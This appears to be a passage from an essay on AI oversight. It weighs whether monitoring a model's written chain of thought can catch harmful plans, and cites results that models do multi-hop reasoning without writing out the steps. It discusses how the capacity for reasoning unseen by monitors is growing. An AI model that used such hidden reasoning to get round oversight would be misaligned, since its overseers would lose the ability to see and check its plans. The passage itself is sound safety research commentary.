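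The forum reader who thought Balesni and colleagues had retreated too far agreed that such tests are useful, but had learned more from the reversal curse than from a Google DeepMind study of monitoring. The reader saw the reversal curse as a basic finding that shows where it is wrong to think of a language model as a weaker version of a person. The reader also expected direct tests of monitoring to become more informative as models become more dangerous, because the experiments could then come closer to the real threat.

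This is a good reason to keep running experiments like the one with Russ and Hay. They don't replace testing an agent, though, because they can correct a mistaken idea of how models learn without showing what a particular model can do unobserved.

#### After the 2026 results

It is no longer safe to assume that a frontier model must write down the bridge between two facts, as the simplest version of the argument does. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered most of the paper's two-hop questions without written steps, and GPT-6 Astra has since managed longer chains.

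Written reasoning can still reveal a good deal about long tasks, because these results don't show that a model could carry out a long and harmful task without writing anything. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes of human work, and most serious projects take far longer. But the amount of work that models can do without written reasoning has been doubling about once a year, so a safety case that depends on this limit needs new measurements for each model, using tasks close to the ones that cause concern.
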